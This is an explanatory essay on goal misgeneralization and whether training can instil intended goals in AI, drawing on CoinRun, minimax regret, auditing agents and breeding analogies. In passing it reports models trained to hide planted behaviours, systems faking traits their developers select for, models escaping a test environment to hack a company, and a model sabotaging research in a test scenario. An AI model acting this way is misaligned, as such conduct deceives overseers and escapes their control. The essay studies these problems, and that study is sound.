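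Suppose, for illustration, that a million and one goals fit the training data and only one of them is intended. If training were equally likely to end at any of them, the intended goal would have about one chance in a million. Now suppose that, compared with the intended goal, training is four times as likely to end at one simple proxy and a billion times less likely to end at each of the remaining 999,999 goals. The intended goal's chance rises to about 20%, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the proxy, even though the other unintended goals vastly outnumber it.

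I think this is roughly where Belrose and Pope's objection leaves the argument.

This argument defeats the inference that training will probably instil a wrong goal because there are so many of them, but it does not show that the goal training favours is the right one. A network that does well on new examples of the same kind has avoided memorization. The CoinRun agent had done so too, and it reliably finished levels it had never seen as long as the coin was at the end. Its performance on those levels did not reveal that it was pursuing a proxy.

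### Whether training is chaotic or merely biased

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that training may be so chaotic that running it twice would produce AIs with different preferences. The blogger Zack Davis objects that if chance picked among many different minds that fit the data, it would be hard to explain how developers turn base models into useful assistants. He cites research in which separately trained networks were connected by paths through weight space along which performance stays good, and other research in which networks trained on different data developed closely matching internal representations. He does not think this makes alignment easy, because he thinks the hard part is knowing which data would imply the behaviour one wants.

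Davis's evidence counts against the view that the outcome of training is a matter of chance. But good performance all along a path between two networks does not show that they would agree in situations unlike the test data, and D'Amour and colleagues found models that disagreed in such situations. The results on goals are more consistent. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents misbehaved in the same way across several training runs with different random starts. A designer can study and correct a predictable failure, but the CoinRun agent's misbehaviour shows that consistent results do not ensure that an agent has learned the intended goal.

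In an earlier dialogue, *The Standard Analogy*, Davis gives both sides good arguments. His optimist, Simplicia, argues that natural selection acted only on which genes spread, whereas developers can specify billions of inputs and the outputs they want. She adds that neural networks favour simple functions, because training is roughly like choosing weights at random until a set fits the data, and random weights are much more likely to compute something simple. She concludes that the simplest function that predicts web text is probably just a text predictor, with no hidden goal.

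His pessimist, Doomimir, accepts some of this. His example is arithmetic modulo a number, which works like the hours on a clock. If somebody searched for the shortest program that got every sum right up to a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), he would expect it to get larger sums right as well, although a vast number of other programs that fit the same sums would not. But he says that whether a solution carries over depends on the particular training cases, new cases and search method. In his example of natural selection, the first solution found did not carry over to the modern world.

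Simplicia agrees that the answer depends on the details, so the two disagree less than they seem to. She thinks researchers can learn enough about those details to choose their training accordingly, while he thinks the target is too narrow for that. Neither position follows from the fact that several goals fit the data.

### When the simple solution is a proxy

A bias towards simplicity helps when the intended goal is the simplest one that fits the training cases. This is true of clock arithmetic, and Simplicia cites research confirming that a network trained on such sums had learned an algorithm for them. The intended goal is less likely to be the simplest when it refers to something the system can observe only indirectly.

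Langosco and colleagues give two reasons to expect a proxy to be easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may depend on simpler features. For example, "move right" is simpler than "find the coin". A proxy may also come up more often than the goal, which gives the system more practice at it. They illustrate the second reason with a game in which an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

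In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem, matching colour rather than shape, in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice was an error, since the training had never settled whether colour or shape mattered. But this bias towards colour would have disappointed a designer who cared about shape, and the designer could not have predicted it from the reward.

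Image classifiers have learned simple, unintended proxies with more serious consequences. Shah and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. A system for detecting pneumonia on X-rays was more likely to report the disease in images from hospitals with sicker patients.

The bias can persist even when the training data separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent improved, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues found a similar bias in a game where an agent gathered apples and used shields against monsters. An agent trained on episodes of only 25 steps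 seldom saw a world without monsters. In longer episodes, it kept collecting too many shields after it had destroyed the monsters, even though it had been rewarded for apples and never for shields. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this problem.

These results suggest that the 2% figure from CoinRun may not be a general rule. The number of distinguishing cases a system needs depends on how strongly its training method favours the proxy, and the designer first has to know which cases to include. Automated searches can help find these cases, but only among situations that someone has thought to include in the search.

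For the goals that people most want AI systems to have, it is hard even to guess which candidate is simpler. In the code example, predicting the engineer's verdict could be more complicated, because it requires modelling both the code and the engineer's blind spots. But a network that has already learned to predict human writing may have a good model of human judgement, which could make imitating the engineer easier. Because the labels fit both candidates, researchers would have to train such systems and test them on faults that the engineer misses to find out.

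The second premise of the argument from evolution is therefore right about what can happen, and data alone cannot guarantee the intended goal. How often training goes wrong depends on inductive bias, and we can learn little about that from the 2022 demonstrations, because researchers built many of them to fail. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest varying, one by one, the features that stayed fixed throughout training and counting how many changes expose an unintended goal.

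## Why designers cannot list every situation in advance

Langosco and colleagues improved their CoinRun agent by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels. They could do this because they already knew that the coin's position mattered. According to the fourth premise of the argument from evolution, designers will often lack such knowledge because they cannot list in advance the situations that matter.

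### Three kinds of gap

Suppose a company trains a self-driving car on a million traffic situations, each described by thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining, whether it is dark and whether there is a cyclist ahead. Thirty features can combine in 2^30 (1,073,741,824) ways. Even if no two training situations had the same combination, the training would cover fewer than one combination in a thousand. Ten more features would multiply the number of combinations by 1,024.

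The car does not need separate training on most of these combinations. A red light means stop whether or not it is raining. The combinations that matter are those in which features interact, as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. More data helps because it can reveal which features interact, and the car can then handle many combinations it has never encountered.

Other situations are simply too rare to turn up. If a situation has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance that it never occurs in a million training cases is

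(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

If the company's cars then meet a billion situations on the road, they will meet this one about a thousand times. More data helps here too. With ten million training cases, the chance of missing it falls to about 0.005%. But there may be a great many rare situations. If a million different ones each have a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, ten million training cases will miss about 99% of them, and the cars will meet one of the million about once in every thousand cases on the road.

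More data does not help with situations that do not exist yet. Their chance of occurring in a training case is zero, so by the same formula the chance of missing them in n cases is (1 − 0)^n, which is 1 for every n. No quantity of traffic recordings from 2010 would include a rental e-scooter lying across a cycle lane. Designers can simulate a situation before it exists, but only if someone has thought of it.

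A new situation does not always cause a failure. A self-driving car that treats e-scooters like bicycles will probably drive safely around them. The greater danger comes from situations that a capable system creates in pursuit of its proxy, as people did when they invented contraception.

### Prohibiting failures one at a time

When designers cannot foresee every failure, prohibiting each one as they discover it may not prevent new ones. Two articles from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explain why.

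Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how a designer can choose a goal because the best way he can think of to achieve it is a good one, but the system then finds a more effective way that he did not consider. At a conference in 2009, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should seek ever greater improvements in compressing the data from its senses. He expected this to motivate art and science, since understanding a pattern lets one describe it more briefly. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could improve its compression more by building a device that encrypted long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then revealed the key. The strings would look random until the key arrived, and then they would compress to almost nothing. Art and science may have been the best options Schmidhuber considered, but the AI would choose from a larger set.

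Schmidhuber could have prohibited such devices. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that if a penalty rules out a system's favourite option, the next-best option will often be a close variant that the penalty does not cover. In its main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. The AI tells jokes and takes out the rubbish until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalise all the drugs on the official schedule, so it plans to research a new one. After further prohibitions, it considers paying people to administer heroin, then advertising heroin so that people will take it voluntarily. After the programmers block that too, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Later it becomes able to alter people's brains directly, and by then the programmers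 can no longer edit its goal.

Suppose a designer of human motives wants people to have as many children as they can. She foresees the condom, so she gives everyone an instinctive revulsion to it. A couple who want sex but no more children will use the pill instead. If she makes the pill revolting too, they can get an intrauterine device or be sterilised. Even if she rules out every drug, device and operation, they can still use withdrawal, as French couples did in the eighteenth century. Each prohibition blocks one method, but the couple still don't want more children. A stronger desire for children would work better because it would discourage the use of every method, including those the designer had never heard of.

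The series might also end by itself if each substitute is less reliable or less pleasant than the one before, because the couple may eventually find it easier to have another child. An incomplete list of prohibitions can therefore do some good. According to Arbital, the problem arises only if the system is searching for ways to reach a goal, it has a rich choice of actions, and its designers cannot define exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight is strategically equivalent to it, but nobody can check every chemical in this way. A system that has only learned to run to the right, as the CoinRun agent apparently had, will not look for a way around a prohibition.

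The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on the article, agreed that a system told to maximize something except in certain bad ways "looks totally doomed". But he expected sensible developers not to build one for that reason. He argued that if they cannot define what they want, they should avoid building a system that maximizes a definition. This is a fair objection to the happiness example. It is less clear that the argument helps developers who correct a learned system by adding training examples of each fault they find, since they are also patching known failures.

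*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* raises the possibility that a system could learn from the patches. After several patches, it could work out what they had in common and avoid similar behaviour without waiting for the next one. If it drew the right lesson, it would need fewer patches. But patches about heroin, cocaine and advertising fit both "leave people's choices to them" and "stay away from drugs", and only the first rules out altering people's brains by other means. Arbital also expresses doubt that examples labelled by people would settle every aspect of what they value.

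Arbital suggests permitting approved kinds of action instead of prohibiting bad ones. The list would still be incomplete, but an omission would usually block a useful action rather than let a harmful one through. Many useful actions would be blocked, because the main reason to build a very capable system is that it can think of things its designers have not.

### How contracts and laws cope with gaps

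*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing a reward for an AI with writing a contract. In theory, a contract could specify what a worker receives for every action in every possible circumstance. Economists call this a complete contingent contract and recognize that writing one is routinely impossible. The parties cannot imagine every circumstance, drafting takes time and money, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later and can renegotiate.

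Even a contract that looks complete may have gaps. A buyer might agree to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. Neither side means that the seller must deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

Adding a reward to an incomplete list can also make the outcome worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount an example from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a school pays a teacher according to her pupils' test scores. She spends more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which the tests do not measure. The school may do better to pay her a fixed salary. Similarly, rewarding a system for something easy to measure may draw it away from whatever the designer's list still omits.

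People cope with incomplete contracts partly by reading unwritten terms into them. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. If somebody later puts a vase in its path, it will knock the vase over, since its reward doesn't penalize that. A human mover with an equivalent contract will walk around the vase. If she breaks it, she may have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. Courts and customs supply the missing term, and she can predict what they would require.

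Telling the robot never to break anything would not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the boxes might contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, in which case nobody would mind about the vase, unless it was sacred to the patients. They conjecture that AI systems will need to predict what a community would condemn in each context, and to count that against an action. Language models have made this prediction much easier than it was in 2018, because they are trained on human writing, which contains a lot of information about what people condemn. But a system that can predict disapproval need not be disposed to avoid it, so even if developers teach it general principles instead of specific cases, the question of what goal it has learned remains.

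Laws also have gaps because legislators have not fully settled what they want. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges of general terms "open texture". He thinks legislators face both ignorance of fact, because they cannot know every combination of circumstances the future will bring, and indeterminacy of aim. When they made the park rule, they decided that quiet mattered more than access for cars, but not whether it mattered more than the pleasure of children with toy cars. They will have to choose when the case comes up.

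Hart's point complicates the idea of an intended goal, because designers may not yet want anything definite in some situations they have not thought of. Even perfect training could not instil a preference that the designers do not have. The best a system could do in such a case might be to ask them.

A rule can also fail in a situation that its words plainly cover. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Lon Fuller's 1958 reply to Hart. Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is obviously a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles should keep it out. Designers who checked only the borderline cases of their instructions would miss this kind of exception.

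Hart still thought rules were useful. A law against killing works well because, although people kill one another in all sorts of circumstances, few of those circumstances change how we regard the killing. The exceptions, such as self-defence, are fairly easy to state. Where circumstances matter more, the law relies on vaguer standards. Drivers, for example, must take reasonable care, which usually means stopping to look and listen, though perhaps not if they are rushing a bleeding man to hospital. Courts decide afterwards whether a driver met the standard. AI designers can rely on judging behaviour afterwards only if their system's mistakes are small enough to survive and they can still correct the system.

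### Looking only for the cases that matter

The best reply to the fourth premise is that designers need only the cases where the intended goal and its likely proxies call for different behaviour, not a complete list of situations. They may be able to find these cases automatically.

A philosopher writing in the magazine Persuasion (2026) argues that even a billion examples of moral and immoral action are consistent with infinitely many principles, so an AI might learn one that forbids demolishing Phoenix but allows demolishing Tucson. This is logically true, but inductive bias makes training unlikely to produce a principle that treats the two cities differently for no reason. One well-chosen case can also rule out several likely proxies for the intended goal at once. For example, if an agent takes a coin in the middle of a video game level, it is not just moving right, heading for the wall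 or trying to finish the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, accept that training cannot cover every situation an agent will face. They propose a way to find the cases that matter without knowing the proxy goal beforehand. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal in that level. In their main example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere are mostly distinguishing, because a mouse that heads for the corner will usually miss it.

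Ordinary training looks for the highest average score, so a rare failure costs little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret instead, which measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible result:

regret on a level = best possible expected score − the agent's expected score

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Suppose, for illustration, that the cheese is in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000, and that finding it scores 1. The two measures favour different mice:

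| Mouse | Average score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 0.999 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, but fails 0.2% of the time in every maze | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Training for the best average score favours the mouse that ignores the cheese, while minimax regret favours the slightly clumsy mouse that wants it. Searching for mazes with the highest regret is more useful than searching for those with the lowest score. If a wall cuts the cheese off completely, every mouse scores 0 and practising on that maze teaches nothing. A search for low scores could select this maze, but a search for high regret would skip it because its regret is also 0.

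Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one result about ordinary training and another about minimax regret training. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let ε be the amount by which a trained policy may fall short of the best possible result, with scores running from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, ordinary training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in use, because failing every distinguishing level would lower its average training score by at most α. With minimax regret, a policy within the same tolerance must score within ε of the best possible average on any mix of levels from the space that the search covers. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle have no regret anywhere, so an agent within the tolerance has a regret of at most ε on every level.

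This guarantee is much stronger than anything ordinary training offers, but it assumes that the designers can train on distinguishing levels once the search has found them, and that they reward the agent correctly on those levels. Neither is a problem in a maze. But in the earlier example of a model that judges code, the search would find exactly the cases that the engineer labels wrongly. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that capturing a developer's intent in a formal objective is practically impossible. If they are right, some of the cases that a search finds will also have wrong rewards, though this matters far less when the goal is finding cheese than when it is being helpful.

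### How well the search works in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In the first game the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests, as in the earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Ordinary training kept producing agents that pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. Rare situations are therefore a bigger problem than the coverage arithmetic suggests, because in games like these a situation that appears once in a million training cases has practically no effect on what the agent learns.

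The researchers compared this with two methods that search for high-regret levels. One stores the levels where regret seems highest and trains on them repeatedly. The other also randomly edits the stored levels. In the corner game, both methods taught the mouse to find the cheese when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The editing method did best when the researchers gave it the exact regret. It then worked in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

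When the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, storing levels could not help because there were none to store. Editing could help if the edits could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, for example by moving the cheese. This is encouraging because the search produced cases that the original distribution lacked, but the researchers had to supply the kind of edit that made it possible.

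Exact regret also cannot be computed for a task such as running a business. The researchers could compute it for mazes because an algorithm could solve each one. As a practical substitute, they compared the agent's current score with its best past score on the same level. This failed in the chest game, where distinguishing levels had ten keys but only three chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high score by luck. Its best past score was therefore low, which made its regret look small. As a result, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

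Later work confirms that this difficulty is general. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that calculating exact regret in a complex environment is intractable because it requires already knowing the best policy. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem worsens in larger environments. Their own estimate performed better, but their agents too were learning in simulated environments.

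Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that more capable AI systems should be better at finding high-regret situations. That would be an advantage over natural selection, because the same ability that creates new situations could help to find them first. But the search would still be limited to what its simulator can represent. A search for failures in a simulation of ancestral human life might well have found the withdrawal method, but it could not have found the contraceptive pill unless the simulation included the relevant chemistry.

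### Searching for faults in language models

Developers can search a language model for faults by having another AI question it at length. Researchers measure how many faults such a search finds by first planting some. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours the company had planted in test models.

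In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and apparently harder test. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained four versions of a model for each. They also trained all 56 models not to confess. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most effective extra tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

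The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned it from example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when the researchers used their stronger method of training the models not to confess. Nobody knows which of these models, if any, resembles one that has acquired a fault by accident, and a better investigator than Haiku might find more. So the 58% shows that a search can miss many faults of kinds its designers have already thought of, but not how many natural faults developers would catch.

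A search's results also depend on where it starts. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent the results of Petri, an automated auditing program that had started from 106 standard instructions. The agent then identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. The standard instructions mostly described opportunities for high-stakes sabotage and were not written to cover every kind of fault. Automation spared the researchers from listing situations one by one, but they still relied on a list of starting points that someone had written.

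## What designers can do that natural selection could not

Designers who cannot list every situation in advance may still have ways to instil the goal they intend. They can choose what a system learns from, select among versions of it with a purpose in mind, draw on ideas it already has, and explain their reasons. Natural selection could do none of these things. The fifth premise of the argument from evolution is that these advantages do not make up for the situations designers cannot list.

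### Choosing what to reward

Genes build circuits that make some experiences pleasant and others painful, and the brain then develops its desires by learning from what happens to it. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) concludes that evolution is a poor model of AI training. Evolution changed the reward circuits slightly in each generation, while each brain learned for a lifetime from the rewards those circuits supplied. If someone learned a habit that would leave them with fewer descendants, evolution did nothing to correct it during their lifetime.

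On this account, a woman born in 1990 learned to want sex in a world that already had contraceptives, because her reward circuits made sex pleasant whether or not it could lead to pregnancy. Pope therefore describes ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs on different data, rather than as a single system before and after its release. If he is right, the lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding behaviour they do not want. This is much easier for them than it was for evolution, because a developer who notices such behaviour during training can stop rewarding it, add better examples and train again.

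Pope also uses the two processes to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly, which people often cite as a precedent for the "sharp left turn" that Soares predicts. Suppose a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. Between one genetic adjustment and the next, the brain makes

2 per second × 31.5 million seconds a year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates

For most of the history of life, what an animal learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass even one part in 10,000 of their learning to the next generation through culture, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. Pope says that to repeat this, a developer would have to build, inside the system, a learner whose rewards ignored the developer's aims, give it about a billion times as much learning as the process that built it, and leave it unsupervised. He compares evolution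 to a carmaker whose cars explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers would learn almost nothing from its crash records.

Pope gives a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the suddenness of the human case, or to end up as far from its designers' aims as people are from maximizing their fitness. He gives less reason to expect no gap at all. Selection shaped people's reward circuits when sex regularly led to births, and the same circuits now operate where it need not. The circuits did therefore move from one environment to another, even if the brain that learns from them did not.

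A developer's position also becomes more like evolution's once people start using the system. Nobody chooses in advance which documents an assistant will read on a customer's computer, or checks every step it takes there. The weights usually stay fixed during use, but the model still adapts to what it has read, so training has determined how it will respond to experience that no developer has seen. If the system also kept learning from its work, its developers would have set the method of reward but not the individual rewards, much as evolution did.

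Designers can keep a system's weights fixed while it is in use, record events that it handled badly, and retrain it on those records after people have reviewed them. Evolution had no such procedure. But retraining only prepares the system for the next time it meets a situation, and the first time still happens without supervision.

Pope sees a related risk in AI systems that refine their own training data. He thinks developers can manage it, but worries that repeated rounds of refinement could create strange feedback loops that lead a system away from human values. His contrast with evolution rests on people choosing the data, so it weakens as AI systems produce more of that data.

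His general optimism comes from expecting that rewarding an action in one circumstance mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar circumstances. That is plausible, but which circumstances count as similar depends on what the system has learned. To a person watching CoinRun, a level with the coin halfway along obviously calls for stopping there, but the agent ran through it as it had run through all the others.

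Pope also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in building models, and expects ordinary engineering to be able to fix any conflict between a technique and an advance. If that is right, developers won't have to start again with each new kind of model. But a technique can stay compatible with new kinds of model and still instil goals that fail in unfamiliar situations.

### Selecting with foresight

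Paul Christiano thinks training is more like animal breeding than natural selection, because people can deliberately shape what they train. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he imagines a programme that breeds humans for friendliness and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction). He expects it would quite likely produce people with both traits, at least across the range of what people do now. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme carefully and without interruption, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of current humans.

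According to Christiano, developers can keep training a system without interruption as it gradually becomes more intelligent, so each round of training has to preserve good behaviour through only a small increase in capability. In Soares's story, a system learns to behave well and then becomes far more capable, so its good behaviour has to survive one enormous increase. Christiano sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require such a sudden increase.

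*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, compares AI development with dog breeding in reply to Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition among AI systems will make them selfish through natural selection. The basic conditions for natural selection hold in a kennel as they do in a jungle, but in a kennel people control reproduction. They have often killed dogs that attacked people or kept such dogs from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. AI developers likewise decide which models to keep, copy and release. They can also guide how models vary, because they have some idea of what a change to a system will do.

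Boudry and Friederich warn that domestication does not guarantee safety, because the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could keep full control over the development of AI weapons.

Success also depends on what the breeder can observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters". Suppose a breeder has 1,000 puppies. When she enters the kennel, 300 run up to her because they like people, 300 because people bring food, and 400 stay away. She breeds only from the 600 that run up. If puppies simply take after their parents, the whole next generation will run up to her, but half of them will still be interested only in the food. Ten more generations of the same test would not change the proportions. She could separate the two kinds in an afternoon by visiting without food, but she would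 have to think of that test first.

Natural selection can leave a very conspicuous trait in place if nothing tests for it. Tigers look bright orange to humans, but deer have trouble telling orange from green, so an orange tiger can hide from them in a forest. Deer eyesight therefore created no selection pressure for tigers to look green to other animals. Breeders have had unwelcome surprises even with traits they could see, such as the breathing trouble that came with the bulldog's flat face.

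Breeders can tolerate such surprises partly because they start with a dog. They know roughly what dogs do, and a mistake in breeding for friendliness won't produce a dog with abilities far beyond those of other dogs. AI developers start with random weights and end up with systems whose abilities are much broader and less familiar. They have finer control than breeders in one respect, since they can correct a model on billions of individual predictions, but they still judge the result mainly by what it does.

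Three biologists and AI researchers raised this problem against the domestication argument, saying that people will inevitably have to evaluate complex AI systems from the outside. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that breeders worked this way for millennia without understanding genetics. Their ignorance did limited harm because each litter differed only slightly from the one before. The comparison is therefore most reassuring if AI progress is as gradual as Christiano expects, and if developers use the time between models to look for traits they have not been testing.

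A clever system might also work out which traits its developers are selecting for and fake them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide selfish aims only if it were already selfish, and Hendrycks set out to explain how it becomes selfish in the first place. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it does not help a developer whose system has acquired some other unintended goal, because concealment could serve that goal too. Boudry and Friederich put this possibility outside their paper's scope. It is usually called instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal.

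Boudry doubts that AI systems have goals in the sense that animals do. He writes that if nobody asks a language model anything, it will just sit there until the end of time. A commenter on his essay pointed to a recent incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. In the commenter's view, this required competence but no malice. The argument from evolution does not depend on animal drives, since even the agent that always ran to the right had a learned goal.

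### Goals the system already understands

Yudkowsky argued that human motives are crude because ancestral brains could not represent genetic fitness. Language models can represent the goals that matter to their developers, because they have already processed an immense amount of writing about honesty, harm and helping people before post-training begins. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith lists this among many notable differences between AI training and natural selection. Developers can therefore at least try to make honesty one of a model's motives.

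Carlsmith grants that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. He claims only that early understanding makes human concepts more likely to structure the system's motives.

Grandchildren provide a rough test of this claim. Ancestral humans could presumably recognise a grandchild, and the number of surviving grandchildren someone has is a much better guide to their genetic fitness than how much sex they have. If understanding a concept were enough for selection to build a motive around it, we might expect people to want as many grandchildren as possible. Few people do, although most grandparents love the grandchildren they have.

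Perhaps planning two generations ahead was too difficult for ancestral brains to be worth the effort. Or perhaps selection could not act on the concept of a grandchild, because the brain learns it after genes have helped to build the brain, and no gene corresponds to it. This second obstacle is much smaller in a neural network, because training adjusts the same weights that store its concepts. The example of grandchildren therefore shows that understanding a goal does not guarantee having it, but we can't infer from it how often AI training will fail to connect the two.

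A model's understanding of human concepts makes it possible for training to instil the intended goal, but also some of its proxies. For example, a model that has learned about honesty from human writing has also learned about seeming honest, pleasing an examiner and saying what an employer wants to hear. If raters reward answers that look honest to them, training could strengthen any of these.

Christiano is optimistic about breeding but shares some of this concern. He thinks it is more robust for a system to learn a good model of its surroundings than to learn a habit like "generally being nice". Even if a system imitated examples from a person who was trying to be nice, he expects it would be more likely to eventually imitate the process that produced the examples than to become nice. This resembles the earlier case of a model that learns to predict an engineer's verdict on code instead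 of judging whether the code is correct.

Carlsmith's evidence on the other side is that fairly basic training has produced models that behave well, and that this behaviour carries over reasonably well to inputs somewhat unlike the training ones. He complains that people who worry about AI treat each strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the many ordinary successes as evidence that it is easy. That complaint seems fair, because the successes are evidence too, especially about situations like those in which people have observed them.

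He also argues that a system's goals need not be exactly right unless people intend to hand it control of the future. In that case, a powerful optimizer with slightly wrong values could produce a nearly worthless world. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power. He notes that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough for many uses. A system could likewise refuse to seize power for reasons that are strange to us and still be safe, provided it refused in every dangerous situation it actually met.

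This makes the target much larger, but designers still have to hit it in situations they did not foresee. Carlsmith acknowledges that strange motives would make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new case, and that a system might still look for the nearest strategy its inhibitions do not cover.

Human writing also contains many stories about machines that behave badly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model tends to fall back on how its pretraining text would lead it to expect an AI to behave. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models, in a story that gave it a chance to sabotage cancer research. It behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The model presumably still understood what sabotage was, but the researchers think the new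 name partly detached it from the character it had acquired in safety training, so it acted out the role that science fiction usually gives to AIs.

### Teaching reasons as well as cases

If developers can't list the cases, they can try to teach what the cases have in common. Anthropic takes this approach in its main guidance for Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which explains the trade-off between rules and judgement. Clear rules make behaviour predictable, make violations easier to identify and make the model harder to manipulate. But situations often arise that the rules were not written for, and a model that follows them rigidly may defeat their purpose. Judgement can adapt to new situations but makes behaviour less predictable. Askell and colleagues generally favour judgement, but they prefer rules where errors would be severe, and they list some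 things that Claude should never do.

One reason is that they consider Claude capable enough to be given the discretion of an experienced professional. The other concerns generalization. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even in the unusual cases where this did not serve the person. Besides the habit, Claude might learn that it is the sort of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person in front of it, and this could affect how it behaves everywhere. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow fault makes a model misbehave widely, suggest the worry is realistic.

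Anthropic's remedy is to explain its rules. *Claude's new constitution* says that models need to understand why Anthropic wants certain behaviour if they are to apply broad principles to novel situations. For example, the instruction "tell people with chest pain to see a doctor" covers only chest pain. If developers add the reason, that the person's health matters more than finishing the conversation, the instruction also applies to symptoms the developers didn't think of.

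However, developers can convey a reason only through more training, and a model might learn to recite it without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues call this a key risk of training on documents about the constitution.

Askell and colleagues do not assume that training will instil the right values. They ask Claude to put accepting human oversight above its other ethical principles, so that people can correct a version that turns out to have harmful values or mistaken views. But Claude's acceptance of oversight would also come from training, so it could fail in an unforeseen situation. Safeguards that work without the model's cooperation do not have this weakness.

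*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a related method of the same name, which OpenAI uses for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The model receives a request together with a written policy and works out what the policy implies. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the results. The developers then train the model on the best reasoning and answers, with the policy removed from the request so that the model must recall the relevant principles. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward answers that comply with the policy.

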